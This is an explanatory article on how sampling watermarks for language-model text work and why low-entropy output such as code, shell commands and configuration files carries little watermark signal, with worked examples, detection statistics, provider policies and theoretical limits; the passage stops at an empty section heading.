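# Watermarking low-entropy outputs: code, shell commands and configuration text

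## How a sampling watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a language model's output that lets software later recognise the text as machine-made. The signal is in the wording, not in invisible characters or attached labels, so it survives copying and pasting. A sampling watermark, the kind large AI companies now use, acts when the model picks its next word. When several words would work equally well, a secret number called the key determines which one the model writes. Anyone who has the key can later check whether the words of a text agree with it more often than chance would explain.

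The method needs places where the model could reasonably have chosen a different word. Nearly every sentence of an essay has them, but a shell command, a line of code or a configuration file has few, because most of its characters must be exactly right or the program will not run. A provider that forces the watermark in anyway risks breaking the output. How bad the problem is depends on the scheme, particularly on how it treats a word that the model was almost certain to write.

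### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in code it may be a bracket, a run of spaces or half of a variable's name. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. From all the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in that vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

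p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 2 to every logit leaves them unchanged, while adding 2 to half of the logits makes those tokens more likely and the rest less likely.

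A setting called temperature divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. If a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits are 4.6 apart, their probabilities are 99% and 1% at temperature 1, 91% and 9% at temperature 2, and 99.99% and 0.01% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Programmers often choose a low temperature for code, which further reduces the already small variation in token choice.

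Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

For two equally likely tokens, (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the entropy of a coin flip. For (0.99, 0.01) it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits, so about a dozen such positions together have as much entropy as one coin flip. When only one token is possible, the entropy is zero. Low-entropy output is text in which the preceding tokens nearly determine most of the next ones.

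Forced tokens are common across routine tasks. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) measured Llama and Mistral models on such tasks in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* and found that a single token held at least half of the probability in over 90% of next-token distributions.

Entropy describes the distribution before the model picks a token, while surprisal, which some papers call empirical entropy, describes the text the model actually wrote. Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text. A token with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits, and one with probability 0.01 has 6.6 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so two programs of equal length from the same model can differ a good deal in how much room they offered for a watermark.

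### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known sampling watermark, which later papers call KGW or WLLM. For each new token, the generator does the following.

1. It hashes the previous token together with the key. A hash function turns an input into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time.
2. With that number as a seed, it splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
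3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and applies the softmax.
4. It samples the next token from the changed distribution.

The paper starts with a stricter version that never allows the model to write a red token. This watermark is very easy to detect, but it damages text where the next token is nearly fixed. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. In a program, the banned token might be a closing bracket.

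Adding δ is gentler, because its effect depends on the entropy at that position. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one go up by a factor of e², about 7.4. Suppose there are two candidates, one green and one red. If each started at 50%, the green one rises to 88%. If the red one started at 99% and the green one at 1%, the green one rises only to about 7%. Over many such 99-to-1 positions, with the likely token green in half of them, the model picks green 53% of the time, compared with 50% without the watermark. The signal therefore nearly vanishes where one token is almost certain. The watermark can still do harm there, because when the likely token is red, a token that should appear one time in a hundred appears seven times in a hundred, which may produce an odd word in prose or a bug in code.

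Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector uses the key and each preceding token to rebuild the green list for every position, then counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. Text written without the key should hit the green list a share γ of the time, which gives γT green tokens on average with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that average:

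z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One of the paper's own examples is a passage of 36 tokens, generated with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Unmarked text of that length would contain 9 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √6.75, about 2.6. The passage contained 28. That is 19 more than expected, so z is 19/2.6, or about 7.3. (The paper prints 7.4.)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as marked when z exceeds 4. If green counts in unmarked text follow a bell curve, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts pass that threshold. The bell curve is only a rough approximation for short texts. Twenty green tokens would be enough to flag the 36-token passage, and an exact binomial calculation gives an unmarked passage of that length about a 9 in 100,000 chance of having 20 or more. The difference hardly matters for an essay, but anyone using the test to accuse someone over a single command should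 use the exact calculation.

The scheme always gives the same pair of tokens the same colour, so a text that repeats a green pair can accumulate green tokens by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once. Source code is very repetitive, so a detector that follows this advice counts fewer tokens than the file's length suggests.

The other feature is resistance to editing. Each token helps choose the green list for the next token, so changing one token can spoil two positions. If an editor who knows the scheme changes 200 tokens of an entirely green 1,000-token text in the most damaging way, 600 green tokens remain, which still gives a z-score of 6.3 when γ = 0.5. This resistance depends on length, and most commands are too short to have it.

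### The Gumbel watermark

The main alternative leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this family of schemes to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI. For every token k in the vocabulary, the generator derives a number u_k between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. It then writes the token with the largest u_k^(1/p_k), where p_k is the model's probability for token k.

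Suppose the first of two candidates draws u = 0.6 and the second draws u = 0.8. If both have probability 0.5, the generator compares 0.6² = 0.36 with 0.8² = 0.64 and writes the second. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it compares roughly 0.6 with 0.8¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, and writes the first. The unlikely token would have needed a draw above 0.995 to be chosen. The method's name comes from an equivalent recipe, in which the generator adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the maximum. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) also use this recipe in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. Other papers call the method exponential minimum sampling.

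The detector can recompute the u of every token in a text without the token probabilities. It adds up −ln(1 − u) over the tokens. Text written without the key scores 1 per token on average. Marked text scores higher because tokens with a high u were more likely to be chosen. Its average is 1.5 at a 50/50 choice and about 1.05 at a 99/1 choice. The signal is the excess over 1, so the forced token again carries about a tenth as much as the free one.

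Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, call a scheme distortion-free if, over the random draw of the key, it picks every token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. (Other papers say "unbiased".) Unlike the green list, the Gumbel rule has this property at any single position. A token with probability 0.01 still turns up one time in a hundred, whereas the green list could raise that to seven in a hundred. This is a serious advantage for code, because the watermark doesn't make tokens that break the program more likely.

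The guarantee holds on average over keys, but a provider normally keeps one key. Fixing the key removes the randomness, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note that the Gumbel watermark tends to return identical answers to identical prompts. It can also distort a single answer, because whenever the same few tokens recur, the hash produces the same numbers and pushes the model towards the same continuation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that text became noticeably repetitive with prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. They replaced the hash with a long secret list of random numbers, and the generator starts at a random point in the list for each answer. The detector must then search for the point where the text and list line up, which takes longer as the list grows.

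### SynthID-Text and its tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, makes the keyed choice by a knockout tournament. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, illustrates this with the sentence "The weather today is cold and" and four candidates for the next word: grey (50%), overcast (30%), gloomy (15%) and cloudy (5%). The key and the preceding words give each candidate three random bits, for instance 1, 0, 1 for grey and 0, 1, 0 for overcast. The generator draws eight entrants from the model's distribution, with repeats, and pairs them off. The first round compares the entrants' first bits, the second round their second bits, and the third round their third bits. The higher bit wins, and ties are broken at random. In Raschka's example, grey meets overcast in the final and wins because its third bit is 1 and overcast's is 0.

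The detector needs the key and the text but not the tournament. It looks up the bits for each word and averages the number of 1s per word. Three random bits contain an average of 1.5 1s, while the words in Raschka's toy sentence average about 2.3. If an editor replaces two of the seven words, the average falls to 1.7, below the example's threshold of 2. Tsur and colleagues class the scheme as distortion-free because a candidate's chance of entering the tournament depends only on its own probability, and the bits favour no token in advance. When one candidate has a probability of 99%, all eight entrants are that token 92% of the time, so the tournament cannot change the output.

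### How researchers score a watermark

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a detector flags text written without the key, which is a Type I error. The detection rate is the probability that it flags marked text, and the miss rate, or Type II error rate, is one minus the detection rate. Raising the threshold lowers both false alarms and detections, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their scheme in 2023 on some 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens and detected 98.4% at a threshold of z = 4. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, and they missed none of the three quarters with the most entropy.

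Many papers summarise a detector in one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little practical use. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of the same width, with the marked ones centred two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, but the detector finds only 37% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the threshold z = 4, where the false-alarm rate is about 3 in 100,000, it finds 2%. The choice of threshold depends on the use. Scanning a million unmarked snippets produces about 10,000 false accusations at the 1% rate and about 30 at z = 4.

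For code, researchers also check whether the marked program still works. They usually measure this with pass@1, the share of programming problems that the model solves with its first answer. Most of the research uses two sets of Python problems, both from 2021. HumanEval, from OpenAI, has 164 problems, each giving the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), from Google, has 974 beginner's exercises, each with a sentence or so of instructions. A solution counts if it passes a set of automatic tests. Most solutions are a few lines long, so they are harder to watermark than a large codebase but easier than a single command.

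### Which providers mark their text

Until 2026, readers could usually assume that an AI-written script carried no watermark. On 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect, requiring providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. Providers had until 2 December to comply for models already on the market, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

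Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and has the broadest coverage on record. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says it applies worldwide to models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, in the chat apps, the API, Claude Code and the large cloud companies' services. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. Code from Claude therefore passes through the watermark, but Anthropic writes that it generally carries less of the mark than other text because so much of it has to be exact. The mark can still appear in arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. Anthropic gives the token after "2 + 2 =" as an example of a position with nothing to mark. Tournament sampling leaves that token unmarked without any special rule, because nearly every candidate it draws is a 4.

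OpenAI announced its own scheme on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Over the following weeks, it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, while API customers anywhere could turn on the mark for select models. Engadget took this to include code in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated in the EU*. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's documents do not define which output is eligible, so it is unclear whether a shell command that Codex writes and runs itself would count.

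The scheme, textGrain, combines ideas from both of the older families. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe how it splits the vocabulary into random blocks, much as the green list does, and uses keyed Gumbel numbers to favour some blocks over others, while keeping the average over keys equal to the model's own distribution. It also caps the key's influence at a set fraction of the entropy at each position. In an interview with Desmarais for *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Xiang Li, a co-author of the technical report, compared entropy to money and said a developer can decide how much to spend. Where the model has 0.08 bits of entropy, the key gets part of that and ordinary randomness fills the rest, which keeps the answers to a repeated prompt varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, because of this construction, there are edited, low-entropy texts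 in which a detector could find a Gumbel watermark but not a textGrain one.

OpenAI's figures show how much text a detector needs even when the wording can vary freely. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token answers to psychology questions and about 95% of 400-token answers, Rijo reports. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection in 400-token passages from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* says detection is also weak for cooking recipes. The content dictates much of the wording in mathematics and recipes, as it does in code.

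Google's position is less clear. In a 2026 thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first told developers that text from the Gemini API carried no mark. The same person then checked "with the team" and said that text from the API, Google AI Studio and the coding tool Antigravity does carry SynthID. A later reply declined to give starting dates for individual models. One developer also asked whether the mark applies to JSON, a format that many configuration files use, and got no answer. Google DeepMind (2024) had already said that the mark works best on long and varied responses and less well on factual prompts.

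None of the three companies lets the public check a text for a watermark. Anthropic and OpenAI give access to selected organisations, and Google has no self-service detector for the text of its hosted models. Aaronson, whose proposal started this family of watermarks, said he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective public tools, as Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*.

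Better access would not help with the most predictable text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples at the start of their paper, the sentence about the quick brown fox and a `for (i=0; i<n; i++)` loop that adds up the elements of an array. A person or a language model can complete either line from its first few tokens, and both will write the same characters, so no test of the finished line can tell which of them wrote it.

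## Where code, commands and configuration leave room for choice

Few programs are as predictable throughout as that loop. Even a ten-line script usually contains an invented name or a step that could have been written differently. Elsewhere the choice is narrow because the language's grammar permits only one continuation, the user's request calls for a particular one, or the preceding text already determines it.

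### A Python function

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that counts the non-blank lines in a file, and the model answers:

```python
def count_nonblank_lines(path):
    total = 0
    with open(path) as f:
        for line in f:
            if line.strip():  # skip blank lines
                total += 1
    return total
```

Python's grammar requires the colons, the closing brackets, the indentation and the `in` after `for line`. The request requires the function to open the file, tell blank lines from others and return a number. The model chooses the names, so `path` could be `filename`, `total` could be `count`, and `f` could be `file`. It could also reword the comment or leave it out.

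The model could also have replaced most of the body with a single expression, `sum(1 for line in f if line.strip())`. The finished program would look very different, but the model makes the choice at one or two tokens. If the body starts with `total = 0`, the running count follows almost automatically.

Names also offer fewer choices than their number suggests. `total` appears three times, but the second and third have to match the first. If the model gives `total` 50%, `count` 40% and `n` 10% when it first needs a name (invented figures), the entropy there is about 1.4 bits. At the `return` line it is close to zero, because any other name would cause a bug.

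The prompt also affects how much choice is left. A user who asks for the function in a chat window leaves its name and parameter open, whereas a HumanEval prompt for the same task would already fix both in its opening line.

### A shell command

Now suppose the user asks for a `find` command that deletes log files older than seven days. A typical answer is:

```bash
find /var/log/myapp -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete
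```

| Part | What settles it | Other ways to write it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | The request | None |
| `/var/log/myapp` | The request, if it names a directory | `.`, `/var/log`, or a placeholder such as `/path/to/logs` |
| `-type f` | Habit; the command usually works without it | Leave it out, or move it after `-name` |
| `"*.log"` | The request, except for the quoting | `'*.log'` or `\*.log` |
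| `-mtime +7` | The request | `-mmin +10080` |
| `-delete` | The request | `-exec rm {} +` |

The command leaves less room for choice than the table suggests. The three tests `-type`, `-name` and `-mtime` select the same files in any of their six possible orders. If a model used all six equally often, the order alone would have 2.6 bits of entropy, but models learn from people, who tend to write the tests in a customary order. `-delete` has to stay at the end because `find` evaluates its arguments from left to right, and a `-delete` before the tests removes everything under the directory. The two ways of giving the age also differ in effect. `-mtime` ignores fractions of a day, so with `-mtime +7` a file is not deleted until it is eight days old, while `-mmin +10080` deletes it after seven days.

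Many programs accept each flag in a short and a long form, such as `rm -f` and `rm --force`, or let the user combine flags. *NL2CMD* (2023), a paper on translating English into Bash commands, includes the example `rename -vn`, which its parser splits into `-v` and `-n`. The parser also replaces the path and the search patterns with empty slots, leaving only the programs and their flags.

Those slots account for most of the variety in real commands. *NL2Bash* (2018) describes a collection of 9,305 English requests with matching commands, which together use 102 programs and 206 flags. The median word in these commands occurs only once in the collection, mainly because of file names and dates. That variety is of little use to a watermark, though. If the request names `/var/log/myapp`, the model copies it with near certainty. If the request names no directory, the model has to make one up. The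 path then has real entropy, but the user will probably replace it before running the command, which removes the watermark signal in it.

Most requests have more than one correct answer. For *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), three programmers wrote commands for nearly 1,000 requests that users had typed into a public translation tool. They produced several valid commands for most of these requests. But a model may not assign these alternatives equal probability. If it writes `-delete` 98 times out of 100, its output has little entropy at that point, no matter how many other ways there are to delete a file.

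### A configuration file

Docker Compose is a tool that starts programs in isolated containers according to a configuration file. A user who asks it to run version 16 of the PostgreSQL database and keep the data between restarts might get this file, in the YAML format:

```yaml
services:
  db:
    image: postgres:16
    environment:
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: ${DB_PASSWORD}
    ports:
      - "5432:5432"
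    volumes:
      - db-data:/var/lib/postgresql/data
volumes:
  db-data:
```

Docker Compose recognises only certain keys, including `services`, `image`, `environment`, `ports` and `volumes`. PostgreSQL expects the name `POSTGRES_PASSWORD` and keeps its data in `/var/lib/postgresql/data`. The version number comes from the request. The model can choose the names `db`, `DB_PASSWORD` and `db-data`, but the last line must repeat `db-data` exactly.

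The layout leaves a little more room. The four keys under `db` can appear in any of 24 orders without changing the meaning, although `image` customarily comes first. YAML also permits comments and often makes quotation marks optional. JSON has no comments and accepts only double quotes, so the same settings in JSON would leave fewer choices.

### Which tokens have the entropy

Measurements on real models broadly agree with this picture. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) generated HumanEval solutions with StarCoder, an open model for code, using a green-list watermark. They sorted the tokens by type and measured each type's share of the tokens above a series of entropy thresholds. As the threshold rose, the share of names grew from 26% to 63% and that of keywords such as `if` and `return` from 12% to 20%, while that of indentation and line breaks fell almost to zero.

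*EARL* (2025) found a similar division in more than 210,000 tokens of code that describes computer chips. Keywords that open a new branch, such as `if` and `begin`, tended to have higher entropy, while the entropy of `end`, `endmodule` and numbers was close to zero. Entropy is a property of the position, so a `begin` can be nearly certain in one place and one of several options in another.

Entropy also depends on how well the model knows the language. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write seven routines for graphics processors in six programming languages and notations. CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, had one of the lowest average entropies. TVM IR, a notation internal to a compiler, had the highest average for both models and exceeded CUDA on every routine. The paper takes this as a sign that the models know TVM IR less well. By the same reasoning, an obscure configuration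 format would provide more entropy for watermarking than a common one, but part of that entropy would be the model's uncertainty about what is correct.

Entropy alone cannot show whether a model has a free choice. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) points out that a model can be unsure about a number, an identifier or a date when only one value is right. A confident model can also write code that fails. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), the programs that failed their tests had only marginally higher average entropy than those that passed, and the two groups' entropy values overlapped heavily.

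The finding by Tsur and colleagues that one token usually dominates also needs some care. It comes from three models answering finance questions and completing code. A token counts as dominant if it has half of the probability, so an even choice between two names is counted the same way as a nearly certain closing bracket.

### One line against a whole program

The entropy of a whole output is the sum of the entropies at its positions, averaged over the texts that the model might write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use this standard result, the chain rule:

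H(Y₁, …, Y_N) = Σ_t H(Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

Y_t is the token at position t, and each term is the average uncertainty about that token given the earlier tokens. A long program can therefore have a lot of total entropy even if its average token has very little.

These outputs are mostly short. The commands in *NL2Bash* average 7.7 words and symbols. A language model uses more tokens than that because it splits paths and patterns into pieces, but a typical command is still a few dozen tokens at most. Lee and colleagues report an average of 57 tokens for the human solutions in HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. Solutions to the C++ and Java versions of the HumanEval problems average about 100 tokens, and those in ClassEval, where each solution is a complete Python class, average 352.

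Suppose every kind of output had 0.3 bits of entropy per token (an invented figure). A 20-token command would then have 6 bits in total, the same as a choice among 64 equally likely commands. The average Python solution would have 17 bits and the average ClassEval solution 106. The next section covers how many bits a detector needs, but the command is plainly at a disadvantage. Researchers often exclude the shortest outputs from their tests. *SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) lists code, JSON, SQL and HTML as typical low-entropy output but, following earlier papers, tests detection only on outputs of more than 15 tokens, which rules out a command like `ls -la`.

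The total entropy of real text probably grows more slowly than its length. Yang and colleagues found that entropy per token usually fell as the text went on in their experiments with exam questions, news and stories. In code, every name the model introduces also determines later tokens, which is another reason for entropy per token to fall.

*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that looking at one token at a time misses usable entropy. A scheme that marks only tokens above an entropy threshold ignores every position below it, though the small amounts of entropy there can add up. The paper's method generates whole candidate outputs and keeps one that fits the key. But the paper tests it on constrained writing tasks, which it says leave more room for variation than code generation does.

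### Low temperature

*TTMark* (2026) notes that tool-using agents, like code generators, commonly run at a reduced temperature. In the invented Python function example, the model gave three names probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.2, these become 75%, 25% and almost zero, and the entropy falls from 1.4 bits to 0.8.

Lee and colleagues found that EXP-edit, a version of the Gumbel watermark that tolerates edits, was easier to detect in code when sampling was more random. At a temperature of 0.2, its AUROC on HumanEval was 0.489, which is no better than guessing. When they raised the temperature to 1 and stopped discarding the least likely tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.733. At a false-alarm rate just below 5%, the detection rate rose from 9% to 43%.

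Even without a watermark, the same change of settings lowered StarCoder's pass@1 from 33.4% to 18.3%. A provider could hardly accept that drop for a detectable watermark, especially one whose main attraction is that it does not reduce code quality.

The green-list schemes in the same paper were less sensitive to temperature, with AUROC in a similar range at 0.2 and 0.8. This may be because the software adds δ to the logits before dividing them by the temperature. In that case, a temperature of 0.2 turns a δ of 2 into 10, and the push towards green tokens grows by the same factor as the gaps between the tokens' logits.

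### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a base model to predict ordinary text, then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers and often on human ratings of its answers. Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They converted the average entropy into a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would have the same entropy. Tuning divided the branching factor by two to five overall, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some outputs, it fell from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to about 0.3.

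Lee and colleagues also observed this tendency in code. The entropies of StarCoder-Instruct, a tuned version of StarCoder, were so much lower that they tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, instead of the 0.3 to 1.2 they had used for the original. On ClassEval, whose solutions are about six times as long as those in the other Python sets, the extra length did not make up for the tuned model's lower entropy. EXP-edit reached an AUROC of only 0.513, even at a temperature of 1.

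Instruction tuning can make a watermark harder to detect outside code. In 2023, Kuditipudi and colleagues gave 200 instructions to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model from Stanford, and watermarked the answers with EXP-edit. The median answer was about 100 tokens long, and only about 25% were detectable at p ≤ 0.01, meaning a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

The paper explains this with watermark potential, which is one minus the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. Alpaca's answers averaged 0.28 per token, while news-like text from two untuned models, LLaMA-7B and OPT-1.3B, averaged 0.59 and 0.67. Detection became nearly certain once the potential summed over the whole answer exceeded roughly 60. A 100-token answer at 0.28 per token reaches only 28. Tuning accounts for only part of the gap between Alpaca and the untuned models, because answering a question also leaves less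 freedom than continuing a news story.

Current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how this can lead to "entropy collapse", where the model's entropy falls very low during training. The paper traces the collapse mainly to tokens that training makes more likely because they appear in answers that did better than expected. It also finds that developers can control the entropy by changing the weight given to these tokens.

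Entropy does not always decline. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that it sometimes surged in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper treats such a surge as a sign that training has gone wrong, so a provider would hardly want to use it as a source of entropy.

Models that reason before they answer may leave even less choice in the answer. Yang and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning move the final answer into a later, more predictable stretch of the output. A coding agent that has worked out the `find` command in its reasoning only has to copy the command into its answer. The agent made its choices in the reasoning, which the user normally doesn't paste into the terminal.

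### Output that has to fit a schema

Software that calls a model often needs the answer in an exact format. The serving software can enforce the format by giving zero probability to every token that would break it, which is called constrained decoding.

In *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, Zhang and Arora (2026) tested a JSON format for character profiles in which the schema fixes eleven keys, all punctuation and the indentation. The model fills in only ten values: one number, five pieces of free text and four fields with a short list of permitted answers. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) found that about 30% of output tokens across six JSON schemas had no alternative. In one example, after the model writes the name "Maria", the schema permits only a comma and the key `"age":`.

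The 30% figure overstates how much a watermark loses from this, because a model that can reproduce the format would have been nearly certain of most of these tokens anyway. The watermark loses more when a schema removes choices the model would otherwise have, such as key order, optional fields and spacing. Some serving software no longer runs the model for the forced parts. Zhang and Arora's method inserts them directly, so a watermark has no sampling step to act on at those positions.

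Their experiments also showed a kind of entropy that no detector can use, which arises because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. At the first indentation of the profile, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a single-space token a logit of 16.88 and a three-space token 16.63. Between those two tokens, the probabilities are 56% and 44%, which is almost a full bit of entropy. The finished line starts with the same four spaces either way, so a detector that has only the text cannot determine which token the model picked.

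## How much choice a watermark needs

A detector uses only the text and the key, so if it flags `ls -la` when the model writes it, it also flags the same command when anyone else writes it. When the model could have written other strings, how reliably a watermark can identify its output depends on how many such strings there are and how evenly the model spreads its probability over them.

### The limit for a single output

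*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the most a watermark can achieve. The paper treats a complete output, such as a whole command, as one draw from a list of possible outputs. The model writes output x with probability ρ(x), and the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of at most α. For a distortion-free watermark, the limit follows in three steps.

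1. Take one output x. Some people may write exactly x without knowing the key. To keep their false-alarm rate within α, the detector may flag x under at most a share α of all possible keys. (*Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the same step in its own proof.)
2. To catch the model writing x, two things have to happen together: the model writes x, and the key is one under which the detector flags x. The first has probability ρ(x) and the second at most α, so the probability of both is at most the smaller of the two.
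3. Adding this up over all outputs gives the limit:

detection rate ≤ Σ_x min(ρ(x), α)

The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works. He, Liu and colleagues proved in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (2024) that the limit holds for every combination of scheme and detector. No term in the sum exceeds α, so the detection rate is at most Kα for a model with K possible outputs.

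Suppose a model can write a command in one of four forms, with invented probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each form can add at most one percentage point to the detection rate, so the best possible detection rate is 4%.

Huang and colleagues also describe a scheme that reaches the limit. For the four-form command, it assigns 1% of keys to each form. Under one of these keys, the model writes the assigned form and the detector flags only that form. Under the other 96% of keys, the detector flags nothing and the model chooses among the four forms in the proportions 69, 19, 5 and 3, which brings the overall frequencies back to 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%. The detector catches the model's rarer choices more often. It flags a quarter of the copies that the model writes in the fourth form, but only 1.4% of those in the first.

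A detection rate of 90% requires at least 90 forms at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it requires at least 900,000 forms, which is about 20 bits if they are equally likely. The 20-token command in the previous section had an assumed 6 bits of entropy, the same as 64 equally likely commands. Its detection rate is at most 64% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.0064% at one in a million. If the model has only one possible output, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, so the detector does no better than flagging commands at random.

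Identifying a particular source is harder still. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, proved that α/T replaces α in the sum when the mark must identify one of T sources. For the four-form command, a detector could guarantee a rate of only 2% when identifying which of two models wrote it, and at most 0.004% when identifying which of 1,000 customers requested it.

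### Entropy and surprisal

The figure of 20 bits assumes that all forms are equally likely. An uneven distribution with the same entropy can be much harder to watermark. Suppose a model answers a request with the same one-line command 90% of the time and otherwise with a long script, and the scripts have 200 bits of entropy. The answer then has about 20.5 bits of entropy, slightly more than the 900,000 forms have. But even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 11%. Scripts contribute at most 10 percentage points and the one-line command at most 1.

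Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, make the same point using the example of a model that usually ends its answer immediately but occasionally writes a long random string. They therefore state their guarantees in terms of the surprisal of the text the model actually wrote.

A text with s bits of surprisal had a probability of 2^(−s), so a distortion-free watermark with a false-alarm rate of α can get it flagged with a probability of at most α × 2^s. For this limit to reach 100%, the text needs at least 6.6 bits of surprisal at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 19.9 bits at one in a million. The four-form command has 0.5 bits when the model writes the most likely form and 4.6 bits when it writes the least likely.

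### Whose false alarms count

Huang and colleagues use a worst-case false-alarm rate, the highest over all possible writers who do not know the key, including a system administrator who types the most common form of a command every day. Once the provider fixes its key, the detector always gives the same result for a given string. A rate of 1% then means that one key in a hundred would flag the string. A provider that picked such a key would flag the command every time anyone typed it.

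A weaker definition averages the false-alarm rate over writers. Christ and colleagues call a scheme "sound on average" if its detector rarely flags a random unmarked output of the model. The detector can then flag rare forms more often, because few unmarked outputs take those forms. In the four-form example, it could flag the fourth form for 4% of keys, the third for 6% and the second for 2.4%. The average false-alarm rate would still be 1%, and the best detection rate would rise from 4% to 12.4%. But someone who prefers the third form would face a 6% risk of a false accusation.

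Averaging the false-alarm rate over a wider population allows much higher rates for individual commands. If one in a thousand human-written commands is this command, a detector could flag every copy of it and still have an average false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would catch every copy the model wrote but also falsely accuse every person who typed the command. An average may be good enough for estimating how much of a large collection came from a model, but an accusation against one person requires the worst-case rate.

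### Changing the output to strengthen the mark

A provider could give up distortion-free watermarking and let the mark change how often the model writes each output. Huang and colleagues measure this change by the total variation distance ε, the amount of probability that moves from some outputs to others. The detection rate rises by at most ε, so a provider that accepts an ε of 0.05 can gain at most five percentage points.

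He et al. show that even that gain is available exactly when probability moves to outputs that started below α. All four forms of the example command are already above 1%, so changing the balance among them gains nothing, and the limit would be 4% even if the model wrote each form a quarter of the time. To gain ten percentage points, the model would have to write other strings in 10% of its answers, spread over at least ten of them. Some of those strings might be unusual commands that still work, but if the model had four good answers to begin with, many of the others will be wrong.

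### When the detector does not know the model

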